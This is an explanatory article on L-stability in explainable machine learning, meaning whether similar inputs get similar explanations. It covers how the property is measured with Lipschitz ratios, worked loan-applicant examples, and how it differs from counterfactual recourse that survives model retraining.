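# L-stability of explanations: whether similar individuals receive similar explanations

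## What does L-stability refer to?

A method for explaining a machine-learning model's decisions is L-stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. L is a number that caps how fast the explanation may change as the input changes. The idea applies to any kind of input, including images and text, but researchers often illustrate it with lending, where each input describes a person.

Suppose Anna and Ben apply to the same bank for the same loan. They have the same savings and debts, and each has been in their current job for three years. Anna earns €2,400 a month and Ben earns €2,405. The bank refuses both. It tells Anna that the main reason is her low income and tells Ben that the main reason is his short time in his job, although a €5 difference in monthly income hardly accounts for the different reasons.

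The bank bases its decision on a *model*, a function that turns a list of numbers about a person into a score between 0 and 1. The bank fitted the model to records of past loans and lends when the score exceeds 0.5. The list of numbers is the *input*, and each number in it (income, savings, debts, years in the job) is a *feature*. Many models combine their features in ways too complex for anyone to follow, so the bank also runs an *explainer*, a procedure that takes the model and one input and returns an explanation of the model's output for that input. The explainer produced the reasons in the two letters. Anna's and Ben's scores may be almost identical, say about 0.41 for both, while their explanations differ greatly.

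One form of explanation, an *attribution*, gives each feature a number for how much it counted. Anna's might give income −0.20 and years in the job −0.03, and Ben's might have the two figures swapped. Another form, a *counterfactual explanation*, is a nearby input for which the model would have given the desired decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form to help people understand automated decisions about them, contest them, or work out what to change before trying again. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

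That last use leads to *recourse*, which means changes that a person can make to their own features in order to obtain the desired decision. Not every counterfactual explanation offers recourse, since some depend on features a person can't change, such as being ten years younger. When explanations do offer it, different explanations can lead people to act differently. If Anna learns that earning €2,700 a month would have been enough, and Ben learns that five years in his job would have been, she looks for better-paid work and he stays where he is. The difference between their letters does not by itself prove that either is wrong about the model, because there are usually several changes that would each reverse the decision. Wachter and colleagues thought that several counterfactuals might often help a person more than the single closest one.

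### How explainers arrive at their explanations

Much of the discussion of stability concerns a few well-known explainers. One is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered copies of the input by deleting random parts of it, such as words from a text, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a limited number of features to those outputs, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original, and uses the weights in that sum as the attribution.

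Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their explainer, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so Lundberg and Lee also offer an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted sum much as LIME does but takes the weights of the copies from game theory.

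Gradient saliency is older and simpler than LIME and Kernel SHAP. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The method is very quick because a single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, but it needs access to the model's internals, while LIME and Kernel SHAP need only its outputs.

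A closest counterfactual comes from a search: among all inputs that would receive the desired decision, find the one at the smallest distance from the person's own. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, write a common version of the search as minimising

(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant, x′ the candidate counterfactual, f the model (with 1 as the desired output) and d the effort of getting from x to x′. A computer typically goes downhill from a starting point until no small step lowers the sum any further. If the terrain has several hollows, two neighbours can end up in different ones, and this is one way in which Anna and Ben might come by different advice.

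### Where the name comes from

The measurable version of the idea goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They say that "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations" and call this property robustness. They measure it using Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. They apply this condition to the explainer instead of the model, and only within a small neighbourhood of each input, since there is no reason to expect very different inputs to share an explanation.

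Their opening illustration uses an artificial dataset with two features. When LIME and SHAP explain a linear classifier on these data, neighbouring points receive much the same attributions. When the methods explain a small neural network on the same data, the attributions vary considerably between some neighbours, and LIME and SHAP often disagree with each other.

The linear case shows that L depends on the explainer as well as on the model. Suppose a lending model's score is a weighted sum of the features. The derivative of the score with respect to each feature is constant, so gradient saliency gives Anna and Ben identical explanations, and L is zero. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, SHAP credits each feature with its weight times the gap between the person's value and the average value. Anna's and Ben's attributions for income then differ by five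 times the weight on income. SHAP is therefore also stable, and with ordinary straight-line distance across all features, its smallest possible L is the largest weight, ignoring signs.

The 2018 paper never uses the term "L-stability". It refers to robustness and "local stability", and uses L only as the symbol for the constant. The name seems to have first appeared four years later in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022), which studies a different subject, whether the advice in a counterfactual explanation still works after the bank has retrained its model. At the end of its review of earlier work, the 2022 paper uses one sentence to distinguish its aim from a perspective "called L-stability which is built on similar individuals receiving similar explanations", citing Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

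Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, repeat the remark and wrongly state that the 2018 paper itself uses the name. The journal version, *Robust Algorithmic Recourse Under Model Multiplicity With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2024), has nearly the same sentence. Sanghamitra Dutta, Saumitra Mishra and Daniele Magazzeni are co-authors of all three papers, and other researchers do not appear to have adopted the name. Even the survey by Mishra and colleagues does not use it, although the same three people are among its four authors and it discusses the 2018 paper at some length. The name is also ambiguous, because L-stability has long referred to an unrelated property of numerical solvers for differential equations.

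The name "L-stability" is rare, and it came with a change of emphasis. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write about inputs, and their reasons concern the explanation itself. They reason that an explanation that holds around a point should stay roughly constant near that point, and that if it does, people can use it in place of the complicated model in that area. "Similar individuals receiving similar explanations" sounds much more like a principle of fairness between people.

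The kind of explanation also changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested only explainers that return attributions, whereas the papers that use the term L-stability are about counterfactual explanations. It is not obvious that the property carries over. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), which Hamman and colleagues cite alongside the 2018 paper, had already raised the question of how much stability to expect from counterfactual explanations, given that they are as local as an explanation can be. It concluded that the notion was appealing but still lacked a proper definition.

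### One word for several properties

Much of the work labelled "stability" or "robustness" concerns something other than L-stability. Mishra and colleagues, in a survey that dates from a November 2021 workshop on AI in finance, use "robustness" as the umbrella term and classify the work by what changes while the rest stays fixed.

- **Input perturbations.** The model stays as it is and the input shifts slightly, in such a way that the model's prediction remains the same or nearly so. Anna and Ben belong here, and so does L-stability.
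- **Model changes.** The person's features stay as they are and the bank replaces the model with another of similar accuracy, for instance after retraining on newer data. Anna may have raised her income to €2,700 by then, only to meet a second refusal.
- **Choice of settings.** Model and person both stay the same, but an analyst alters a setting of the explainer, such as the number of altered copies that LIME draws.

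An explainer can do well in one of these respects and badly in another, so it matters which one an author means. Authors use the terms inconsistently, as examples from Mishra and colleagues show. Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim use "sensitivity" for how explanations respond to changes in the input or the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "robustness" for much the same thing. Alexander Warnecke and colleagues use "stability" for an explainer's dependence on its settings.

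Even "input perturbation" covers more than one situation. Ben is a real second applicant, but most of the studies in the survey used deliberately altered inputs, some of which may never occur in practice. Mishra and colleagues suggest a simpler test, which is to compare the explanations for neighbouring records in an actual dataset. Hamman and colleagues mention another line of research, on counterfactuals that withstand small disturbances of the input. It concerns whether a piece of advice still works when the details are slightly off, which is possible even if Anna and Ben receive quite different advice.

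"Stability can also mean that an explainer gives the same result when it is run again under the same conditions, and *S-LIME* (2021) uses the word interchangeably with "reproducibility". LIME does not guarantee this, because it draws its altered copies at random, so Anna could get different explanations from two runs. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) calls reproducibility "consistency" and keeps "stability" for the comparison of nearby inputs, although it averages the differences between explanations, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look for the worst case. The two properties are connected, because if Anna's explanation varies between runs, that variation does not shrink as her neighbours get closer to her, and so no finite L can hold for single runs.

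The papers that introduced the name L-stability add to the confusion by also using "stability" for a different property. Dutta and colleagues call their measure "Counterfactual Stability", and Hamman and colleagues call theirs "Stability". Both measures estimate whether a counterfactual will survive a change of model, which is the property that both papers contrast with L-stability. Hamman and colleagues' measure contains a local Lipschitz constant, but it is the model's, not the explainer's.

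The same idea, or a closely related one, also goes by other names. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) lists "stability" among its axioms for explainers and gives the example of two similar houses that a model prices at 500,000 and 501,000, where each feature should have similar importance for both houses. This axiom is stricter than L-stability because it also requires very different houses to have clearly different explanations, whereas L-stability only sets an upper limit on the difference. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, also want similar inputs to have similar explanations and call their version "astuteness". They relate it to the probability that the model itself is locally smooth.

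Later work mostly calls the 2018 measure "stability". *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) uses that name and criticises the measure for ignoring the model's internal workings. *There is More to Attention* (2025), which studies image models, calls it the "Lipschitz criterion", or LIP. *RobustExplain* (2026) extends these terms to explanations that language models write in prose. It treats robustness and stability as the same thing, and it measures the distance between two explanations by comparing features of the text, such as keywords, structure and length, instead of lists of numbers.

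The closest recent term is "Lipschitz stability bound", from *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), but that paper uses L differently. There, L limits how fast the model's output changes with the input, and a second constant, L_E, limits how fast the explanation changes with the model's output. Only the product of the two constants limits how far apart Anna's and Ben's explanations can be.

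## How is L-stability measured?

Researchers measure L-stability by dividing the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two corresponding inputs. They look for the largest value of this stability ratio near a given input. The ratio comes from Lipschitz continuity.

### Lipschitz continuity, global and local

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a single number L such that, between any two inputs, the output moves at most L times as far as the input. The function h(x) = 3x is Lipschitz with L = 3, because its output always moves exactly three times as far as its input. For h(x) = x², the output moves by 1 when x goes from 0 to 1 and by 21 when x goes from 10 to 11. This factor keeps growing without limit as x increases, so no single L works unless x stays within a limited range.

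For an explainer that returns the explanation e(x) for input x, the condition becomes

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses the condition in this global form, for all pairs of inputs. An earlier tutorial, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), proposed scoring an explainer by the largest ratio between any two points in the input space.

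Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reject the global form, since distant inputs need not share an explanation. Under their definition, an explainer is locally Lipschitz if for every input x₀ there are a radius δ > 0 and a number L such that

‖e(x) − e(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x₀‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ.

Both δ and L may depend on x₀. The function x² satisfies the definition; at x₀ = 10, for example, δ = 1 and L = 21 are enough. The definition compares each neighbour only with x₀, so Anna's L limits how far Ben's explanation may be from hers, but comparing Ben with a third applicant requires Ben's own L.

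### Two ways to estimate L

Since L is rarely known in advance, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimate it. They fix a radius ε and define

L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x.

The other estimate, L̃(x), uses the same ratio but takes the maximum only over dataset records within ε of x.

Both formulas in the 2018 paper have "argmax" where they need "max", because the estimate is the largest value of the ratio, not the neighbour at which it occurs. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) has "max", but *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) repeats "argmax" and also describes the measure as the largest change in the model's predicted probability. This second mistake is easy to make, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write f for the explainer and most authors write f for the model. It matters because Anna and Ben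 have almost the same score, so a ratio based on scores would be close to zero for them however much their letters differed.

The estimate over all x′ within ε is hard to compute. Most of the explainers that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested aren't differentiable from end to end, so a computer can't follow the ratio's slope from one neighbour to others with higher ratios, and each evaluation is slow. They therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which needs only the ratio's value at the points it tries. The method fits a fast statistical approximation to the ratios found so far, picks the next neighbour where the approximation is high or very uncertain, and repeats. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer.

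They also searched a box instead of a ball, because a box is much easier to search. In a box, each feature may shift by up to ε independently of the others, so the corners are more than ε from the center. They used ε = 0.1, which puts a corner 0.2 away if there are four features and 2.8 away for a digit image of 784 pixels.

Any such search tries a limited number of neighbours, so the largest ratio it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A ratio of 50 shows that L is at least 50, but if no ratio exceeds 0.5, the explainer may be stable or the search may have missed a neighbour with a higher ratio. Ruling out such a neighbour requires a proof. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves an upper bound on L for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over many noisy copies of the input, and for a variant of LIME. The bound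 rises with the model's largest gradient, falls as the noise gets broader, and does not depend on the number of features.

A random search can miss much larger ratios than it finds. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) drew 50 random neighbours per image from a box with ε = 0.1. The largest ratio was 0.0307 for the image classifier ResNet101 and the explainer Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a black image to the input. A directed search that climbs for 100 steps from each of three starting points found 0.0811. Even this may not be the maximum, because the search maximises the difference in direction between the attributions, not the ratio. The directed search also requires a differentiable explainer, so they had to leave out one method that makes discrete choices along the way.

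When inputs have many features, random sampling almost never produces near-identical neighbours. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each shifts at random by up to 0.1, the total distance is almost always about 22.4. The results of Myana and colleagues match this. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet101, the largest change in the attribution was 0.687 and the stability ratio was 0.0307, a quotient of 22.4. For SmoothGrad the figures were 0.139 and 0.0062, which also give 22.4. In this setting the stability ratio is therefore little more than the largest change divided by a constant.

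The estimate over actual records avoids the search by comparing pairs of records once every record has an explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recommend it for categorical data, such as whether someone rents or owns a home, where a small continuous shift has no meaning. They used it on COMPAS, a dataset from American criminal justice, with about 600 test records as the pool of neighbours. They also recommend it where real data vary so little in some directions that artificial neighbours would be unrealistic.

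They call this version weaker, and it depends heavily on which records are in the dataset. An applicant with nobody within ε gets no value, and adding records can never lower L̃. Categorical features also make ε hard to choose. If each category is coded as 0 or 1, any two different records are at least 1 apart, so an ε of 0.1 would leave only exact duplicates, and computing the ratio for those would mean dividing by zero.

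### A worked example

Suppose a bank flags loan applications for a manual check when the income an applicant declares, x₁, differs from the income on their tax record, x₂. Both incomes are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model is f(x) = |x₁ − x₂|. One applicant has (0.50, 0.49) and another has (0.49, 0.50). Both applicants score 0.01.

The explainer is the gradient. For the applicant who declared more than the record shows, it is (1, −1), because declaring still more would widen the gap. For the applicant who declared less, it is (−1, 1), because declaring more would close it. Both gradients are correct, and they are exact opposites. The stability ratio follows in three steps:

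- The inputs differ by (0.01, −0.01), which has length 0.0141.
- The explanations differ by (2, −2), which has length 2.83.
- The ratio is 2.83 / 0.0141 = 200.

If the gap between declared and recorded income is 0.001 for both applicants instead of 0.01, the ratio is 2,000, and if the gap is 0.0001, the ratio is 20,000. The explanations stay 2.83 apart as the applicants get closer to each other, so no finite L bounds the ratio for every such pair. For a linear model, the same explainer always gives a ratio of 0.

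Some neighbours give a higher ratio than the mirror-image applicant. The gradient flips on the line x₁ = x₂, which is 0.00707 from (0.50, 0.49). Just beyond the line, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 400, but it never reaches 400 because the model has no gradient on the line itself. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines the ratio with a supremum, the smallest number that no ratio exceeds, instead of a maximum.

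Yeh and colleagues also point out that the local constant may be infinite when a gradient explains a network of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The model |x₁ − x₂| is a very small ReLU network, the sum of one unit applied to x₁ − x₂ and another applied to x₂ − x₁. They propose using max-sensitivity instead, which is the largest change in the explanation within the radius, not divided by the distance. In this model it is 2.83 for everyone whose radius extends across the line x₁ = x₂. Max-sensitivity is finite as long as the attributions are, and random sampling estimates it more reliably, but it does not distinguish an explanation that flips between near-identical applicants from one that changes just as much between applicants at opposite ends of the neighbourhood.

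The definition has a weakness when δ is free, because L = 0 then satisfies it for everyone who is not exactly on the line, however close they are. We can always choose δ small enough that the gradient doesn't change within that radius. For the applicant at (0.50, 0.49), δ = 0.005 is small enough. Fixing ε prevents this, but the result then depends on ε. An applicant at (0.60, 0.45) is 0.106 from the line, so L̂ is 0 with ε = 0.1 and nearly 27 with ε = 0.2.

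### What the number depends on

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their two estimates "unitless" and say that no single value is ideal, since what is reasonable depends on the purpose of the explanation. Zero is not a safe target, because an explainer that returns the same attribution for everyone achieves it, as Yeh and colleagues note for sensitivity measures in general. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore compare the estimates of different explainers, but differences in scale can easily distort such comparisons.

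If an explainer multiplies all its attributions by ten, the distance between any two explanations grows tenfold and so does L, although nobody's main reason has changed. Explainers work on different scales. SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score, so their sum lies between −1 and 1 for a model that outputs a probability, while gradients have no such limit. A single explainer's scale can also change with the form of the model's output. If a bank explains the log-odds of approval instead of the probability, every gradient becomes at least four times as large. Myana and colleagues' results for ResNet101 suggest how much scale can matter. SmoothGrad's stability ratio is about a fifth of Integrated Gradients', but SmoothGrad is more than three times worse on a relative measure, which adjusts for the size of the attributions and inputs.

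*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats normalisation as a necessary step before many comparisons. A common method rescales each attribution so that its smallest entry becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1, but this can itself create instability. For example, the attributions (0.101, 0.100) and (0.100, 0.101) are almost the same, but rescaling turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are a thousand times further apart.

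The units of the inputs matter just as much. Anna's and Ben's attributions, with −0.20 and −0.03 swapped, are 0.24 apart. With income in euros, Anna and Ben are 5 apart and the ratio is 0.048, but with income in thousands of euros, they are 0.005 apart and the ratio is 48. L is "unitless" only after someone has converted every feature to a pure number, and its value then depends on how they did it. If they divide income by its range in the data, for example, a single very rich applicant widens the range, which shrinks the measured distances between all the other applicants and raises their L.

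Scaling also determines who counts as similar. In raw units, a difference of €5 a month adds as much to the straight-line distance as a difference of five years in the job. For images, the distance between pixel values may have little to do with what a person would call a small change. Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, therefore vary the content of the image in small steps, for instance by rotating a triangle one degree at a time or gradually adding glasses to a face. They also report that Hedström, in a 2020 thesis, tried noise, rotation and other alterations with several distance measures, and concluded that the right combination can easily bias such a test towards a desired result.

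There are just as many ways to measure the distance between explanations. The 2017 tutorial adds up the absolute differences instead of using straight-line distance. This sum would be 283 in the example above, where the straight-line distance is 200. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), another review, also lists measures that compare the ranking of the features, the overlap between the top few, or the angle between two attributions. These measures can give very different results. If one applicant's attributions for income and years in the job are −0.20 and −0.19 and another's are −0.19 and −0.20, the straight-line distance is tiny, but the main reason in the letter changes. If the second applicant's attributions are exactly double the first's, the distance is large, but the letter is the same.

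Huang and colleagues got different results for LIME depending on how they measured the difference between explanations. In one series of faces, they checked whether LIME's explanations changed more when the model's confidence changed more. They found a moderate correlation of 0.42 using the mean squared difference, but no significant correlation using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the attribution to turn one map into the other.

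A counterfactual explanation is itself an input, so the distance between two explanations is in the same units as the distance between two individuals. Multiplying all features by the same factor therefore leaves L unchanged, unlike with gradient explanations. If two applicants to a linear model differ only in a direction parallel to the decision boundary, their closest counterfactuals are as far apart as the applicants are, so L is 1. Gradient explanations give an L of 0 for the same model.

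Finally, an evaluator has to choose whether to report the worst case or an average. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists the largest change within a radius, the average change and the largest ratio as variants in use. A similar choice arises when combining results for many people. Suppose that applicants to the bank with the |x₁ − x₂| model are spread evenly over all combinations of declared and recorded income, and that ε is 0.1. About 74% of them are too far from the line for the gradient to change, so the median L is 0. The other 26% have an L of at least 28, and L grows so large near the line that the mean is infinite. The astuteness of Khan and colleagues avoids both extremes because it is the probability that nearby inputs have explanations that differ by no more than a chosen multiple of the distance between them.

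### Lipschitz stability and continuity

L-stability and continuity are different properties, although some authors treat L-stability as a form of continuity. The 2017 tutorial, for example, introduces its ratio under the heading "explanation continuity". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists the two as separate axioms. An explainer is continuous if the explanation for x′ approaches the explanation for x as x′ approaches x. Lipschitz stability, which the survey defines globally, also limits the rate of change with one finite L for all inputs. Every Lipschitz-stable explainer is therefore continuous, but some continuous explainers are not Lipschitz stable.

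Suppose a model has a single feature x ≥ 0 and computes f(x) = ⅔ x^1.5, so its gradient explanation is √x. For inputs 0 and 0.01 the explanations are 0 and 0.1, so the ratio of the distance between explanations to the distance between inputs is 10. For inputs 0 and 0.0001 the explanations are 0 and 0.01, and the ratio is 100. The ratio has no upper limit, so the explainer isn't Lipschitz-stable, but the explanations still converge as the inputs do. With |x₁ − x₂| the ratio has no limit either, but the explanations remain 2.83 apart however close the people are. According to Sarpong and Commey, raw gradient saliency in practice is not Lipschitz-stable, and its explanations don't converge either.

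A very large measured ratio can have two different causes, and to tell them apart one has to look at how the distance between the explanations changes as the neighbours get closer. A finite L can also be misleading. An explainer that swings smoothly from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) over a distance of 0.0001 is Lipschitz-stable with an L of at least 28,000, but the change looks like a jump to any two applicants on either side of that band.

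## How does it differ from recourse that survives a model update?

Anna needs time to follow the bank's advice, and the bank may retrain its model before she applies again. L-stability does not cover this problem.

L-stability keeps the model fixed, varies the person and compares two explanations. Robustness to model updates keeps the person and the advice fixed, varies the model and checks whether the advice still works. Ben matters only to the first property, and the new model matters only to the second. A counterfactual is a target, and the advice is the change needed to reach it. If a(x) is the change that the bank advises applicant x to make, and f_new is the updated model, the two conditions are

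‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ and f_new(x + a(x)) > 0.5.

L-stability is measured as a number for each applicant, while recourse either survives a model update or does not. Researchers therefore usually summarise survival as validity, the share of counterfactuals that still obtain the desired decision after the update.

### Neither property guarantees the other

Suppose a bank looks at two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and lends when they add up to at least 1. An applicant at (0.40, 0.40) has her closest counterfactual at (0.50, 0.50), so she must add 0.10 to each feature. Another applicant at (0.38, 0.38) must add 0.12 to each. The two applicants are 0.028 apart and so are the advised changes, which gives a stability ratio of 1. No other pair gives a higher ratio, so L is 1.

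This advice is stable, but it takes both applicants exactly to the boundary. If an update raises the required sum from 1 to 1.001, the bank refuses them both again, along with everyone else who did precisely what it advised, and validity falls from 100% to zero.

A safety margin fixes this. If the bank advises everyone to reach a sum of 1.1, the advice still works if the requirement rises by up to 0.1. Everyone has to add the same further 0.05 to each feature, so the differences between people's advice don't change, and L is still 1.

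Advice can also survive updates without being stable. Suppose a lender grants small personal loans and large mortgages but refuses everything in between. The only feature is the size of the requested loan, scaled so that the refused zone runs from −1 to 1. The explainer advises each refused applicant to move to −1.1 or 1.1, whichever is nearer. This advice survives any update that widens the refused zone by less than 0.1 on each side. But an applicant at −0.01 has to move by −1.09, and one at 0.01 by +1.09. These changes differ by 2.18 and the applicants by 0.02, so the stability ratio is 2.18 / 0.02 = 109. For applicants at −0.001 and 0.001 it is 1,099, and it keeps growing as they get closer.

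A bigger margin makes this advice slightly less stable. With targets at −1.5 and 1.5, the ratio for the first two applicants is 149 instead of 109. The lender could remove the jump by sending everyone to 1.1, but an applicant at −0.9 would then have to move by 2 instead of 0.2. Some applicants can't move that far, so stable explanations cannot always give advice that works.

### Four kinds of robustness for counterfactuals

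The two properties belong to a larger family. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research on counterfactuals into four groups.

| Kind of robustness | What varies | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | The bank retrains or adjusts its model | The old advice still works |
| Model multiplicity | Several models are about equally accurate | The advice works for more than one of them |
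| Noisy execution | The person slightly misses the target | A near miss still succeeds |
| Input changes | The applicant's features differ slightly | Similar applicants receive similar advice |

L-stability belongs in the last row. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) gives loan examples for the two middle rows. Under model multiplicity, an applicant might need £5,000 more income according to one model and £15,000 more according to another that is just as accurate, so the advice depends on which model the bank uses. Under noisy execution, an applicant advised to earn £5,000 more manages only £4,800 more and should still get the loan.

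The first three kinds of robustness concern whether a counterfactual obtains the desired decision, while only robustness to input changes compares one counterfactual with another. Of the 35 methods that Jiang and colleagues list, 18 target model changes and only five target input changes. Most studies of input changes measure local instability, the average distance between the counterfactuals of similar applicants, instead of the largest stability ratio.

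Jiang and colleagues describe the possible connections between the four kinds of robustness as largely unexplored, though they cite a proof that robustness to model changes and robustness to noisy execution are independent in general, even for linear models.

### RobX and the Counterfactual Stability score

Dutta and colleagues wanted advice that survives retraining in tree-based ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. The score of such a model changes in steps, so a point with a high score can have close neighbours with low ones. They reasoned that a counterfactual is more likely to survive retraining if it and the points around it have high scores, and if those scores vary little.

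Their Counterfactual Stability score combines these three ideas:

R(c) = (mean of the model's scores around c) − (standard deviation of those scores).

The calculation uses 1,000 random points drawn from a bell curve centred on the advised point c. The curve has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose 800 of the points around one counterfactual score 0.9 and the other 200 score 0.2. The mean is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so R is 0.48. If all the points around another counterfactual score 0.7, R is 0.70. The second counterfactual is the safer choice, although its neighbours have a lower average score.

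The random points surround the place where Anna should end up, not where she is now, so R contains no information about the advice Ben receives. It most directly captures noisy execution, because it shows how the *current* model would treat someone who slightly missed the target. Dutta and colleagues use this as a stand-in for how future models would treat someone who hit the target.

Their search procedure, RobX, improves on the output of an existing method:

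1. The existing method proposes a counterfactual.
2. RobX computes R for the proposal and returns it if R reaches a threshold τ.
3. Otherwise, RobX finds the nearest records in the dataset that the model approves and whose own R reaches τ. Dutta and colleagues call such records conservative counterfactuals.
4. RobX moves the proposal towards each of these records in small steps until R reaches τ, and returns whichever result is closest to the applicant.

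These steps do not ensure that similar applicants receive similar advice. If Anna's proposal is slightly closer to one record and Ben's is slightly closer to another, RobX may move the two proposals further apart.

#### The probability bound

Dutta and colleagues also prove a limit on how often an update can defeat a conservative counterfactual. If τ is above 0.5, the probability that the new model's score falls below 0.5 is at most

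V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²).

Here V is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the new model's score across possible retrainings. The bound follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its average.

For HELOC, a dataset of home equity credit applications, τ is set to 0.65. If V is 0.1, the bound is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0225), or about 31%. If V is 0.05, the bound is 10%. For German Credit, another lending dataset, τ is set to 0.93, and a V of 0.1 gives a bound of about 5%.

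The bound assumes that the new model's expected score at the advised point is higher than R. It also assumes that V is small for every record in the dataset, on the grounds that retraining rarely changes a model much where it has plenty of data. The proof does not show that either assumption holds for an actual bank's updates. It also covers only conservative counterfactuals, which are existing records, whereas RobX usually stops between the original proposal and such a record.

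Some restriction on the update is unavoidable. Dutta and colleagues point out that a new model could reverse every decision of the old one, and no counterfactual would survive that. They add that after a drastic change, such as an economic upheaval, people may want different advice.

#### The results

Very small model updates invalidated many of the closest counterfactuals. Dutta and colleagues tested Feature Tweaking, a method that looks for the smallest change that flips a tree ensemble's decision. When they removed a single record from the German Credit training data and retrained the model with the same settings, only 72.9% of the method's counterfactuals remained valid.

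In a harder test on HELOC, Dutta and colleagues trained the original model on one half of the training data and the new model on the other half. Feature Tweaking's validity was 18.7%, and RobX raised it to 100%. The L1 cost, the sum of the changes to all features, rose from 0.19 to 1.55. Applicants therefore have to change about eight times as much, although Dutta and colleagues say that costs increase "only slightly".

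Requiring counterfactuals to reach a higher score is a simpler remedy that achieved most of the gain in validity at a much lower cost. FOCUS, another method for finding close counterfactuals, had a validity of 29.5% and a cost of 0.21 in the same test. When Dutta and colleagues required its counterfactuals to score at least 0.7 instead of 0.5, validity rose to 92.2% and cost to 0.59. Adding RobX to ordinary FOCUS raised them to 100% and 1.52. However, about half of the counterfactuals from the simpler remedy looked unlike real applicants according to a standard outlier test, compared with about one in twenty for RobX.

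#### Honouring old advice

A bank could avoid the problem by keeping a record of its advice and accepting anyone who followed it, even if the new model would reject them. Dutta and colleagues raise two objections. The bank would have to store a lot of old advice, and keeping its promises after a model update could mean treating two near-identical people differently. Suppose Anna reaches €2,700 and gets her loan because the bank promised it to her, while a new applicant with almost the same features is refused because the bank promised him nothing.

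### A guarantee for neural networks

Hamman and colleagues define a "naturally-occurring" model change by its effect on the scores. Earlier work on neural networks often assumed that an update changes the weights only slightly, but they argue that two networks can have very different weights and still make almost the same decisions. Their definition requires that the score at any point, averaged over the possible new models, equals the old score, that the score for realistic applicants varies little from one new model to another, and that no model's score changes with the input faster than a limit γ.

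Their Stability measure is again an average over k random points around the advised point. From the score of each random point, they subtract γ times its distance from the advised point. The new model's score at the advised point is then at least Stability − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ_m + γ)²σ²)),

where γ_m is the limit for the old model and σ is the spread of the random points. With 1,000 points, σ = 0.1, both limits equal to 1 and ε = 0.05, the chance of failure is about 0.04%.

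This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the theorem also requires every possible new model's average score around the advised point to differ from the old model's by less than half of ε, which is 0.025 here. The theorem thus assumes that no update changes the model much near that point. The exponential term covers only the chance that the random points are unrepresentative, so drawing more of them makes the guarantee look stronger.

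The subtraction is also large when there are many features. With 20 features and σ = 0.1, a random point is on average about 0.44 from the advised point. Even if every point scores a perfect 1, Stability is 0.56 when γ is 1 and about 0.12 when γ is 2. With γ = 2, the guarantee can never show that the score stays above 0.5.

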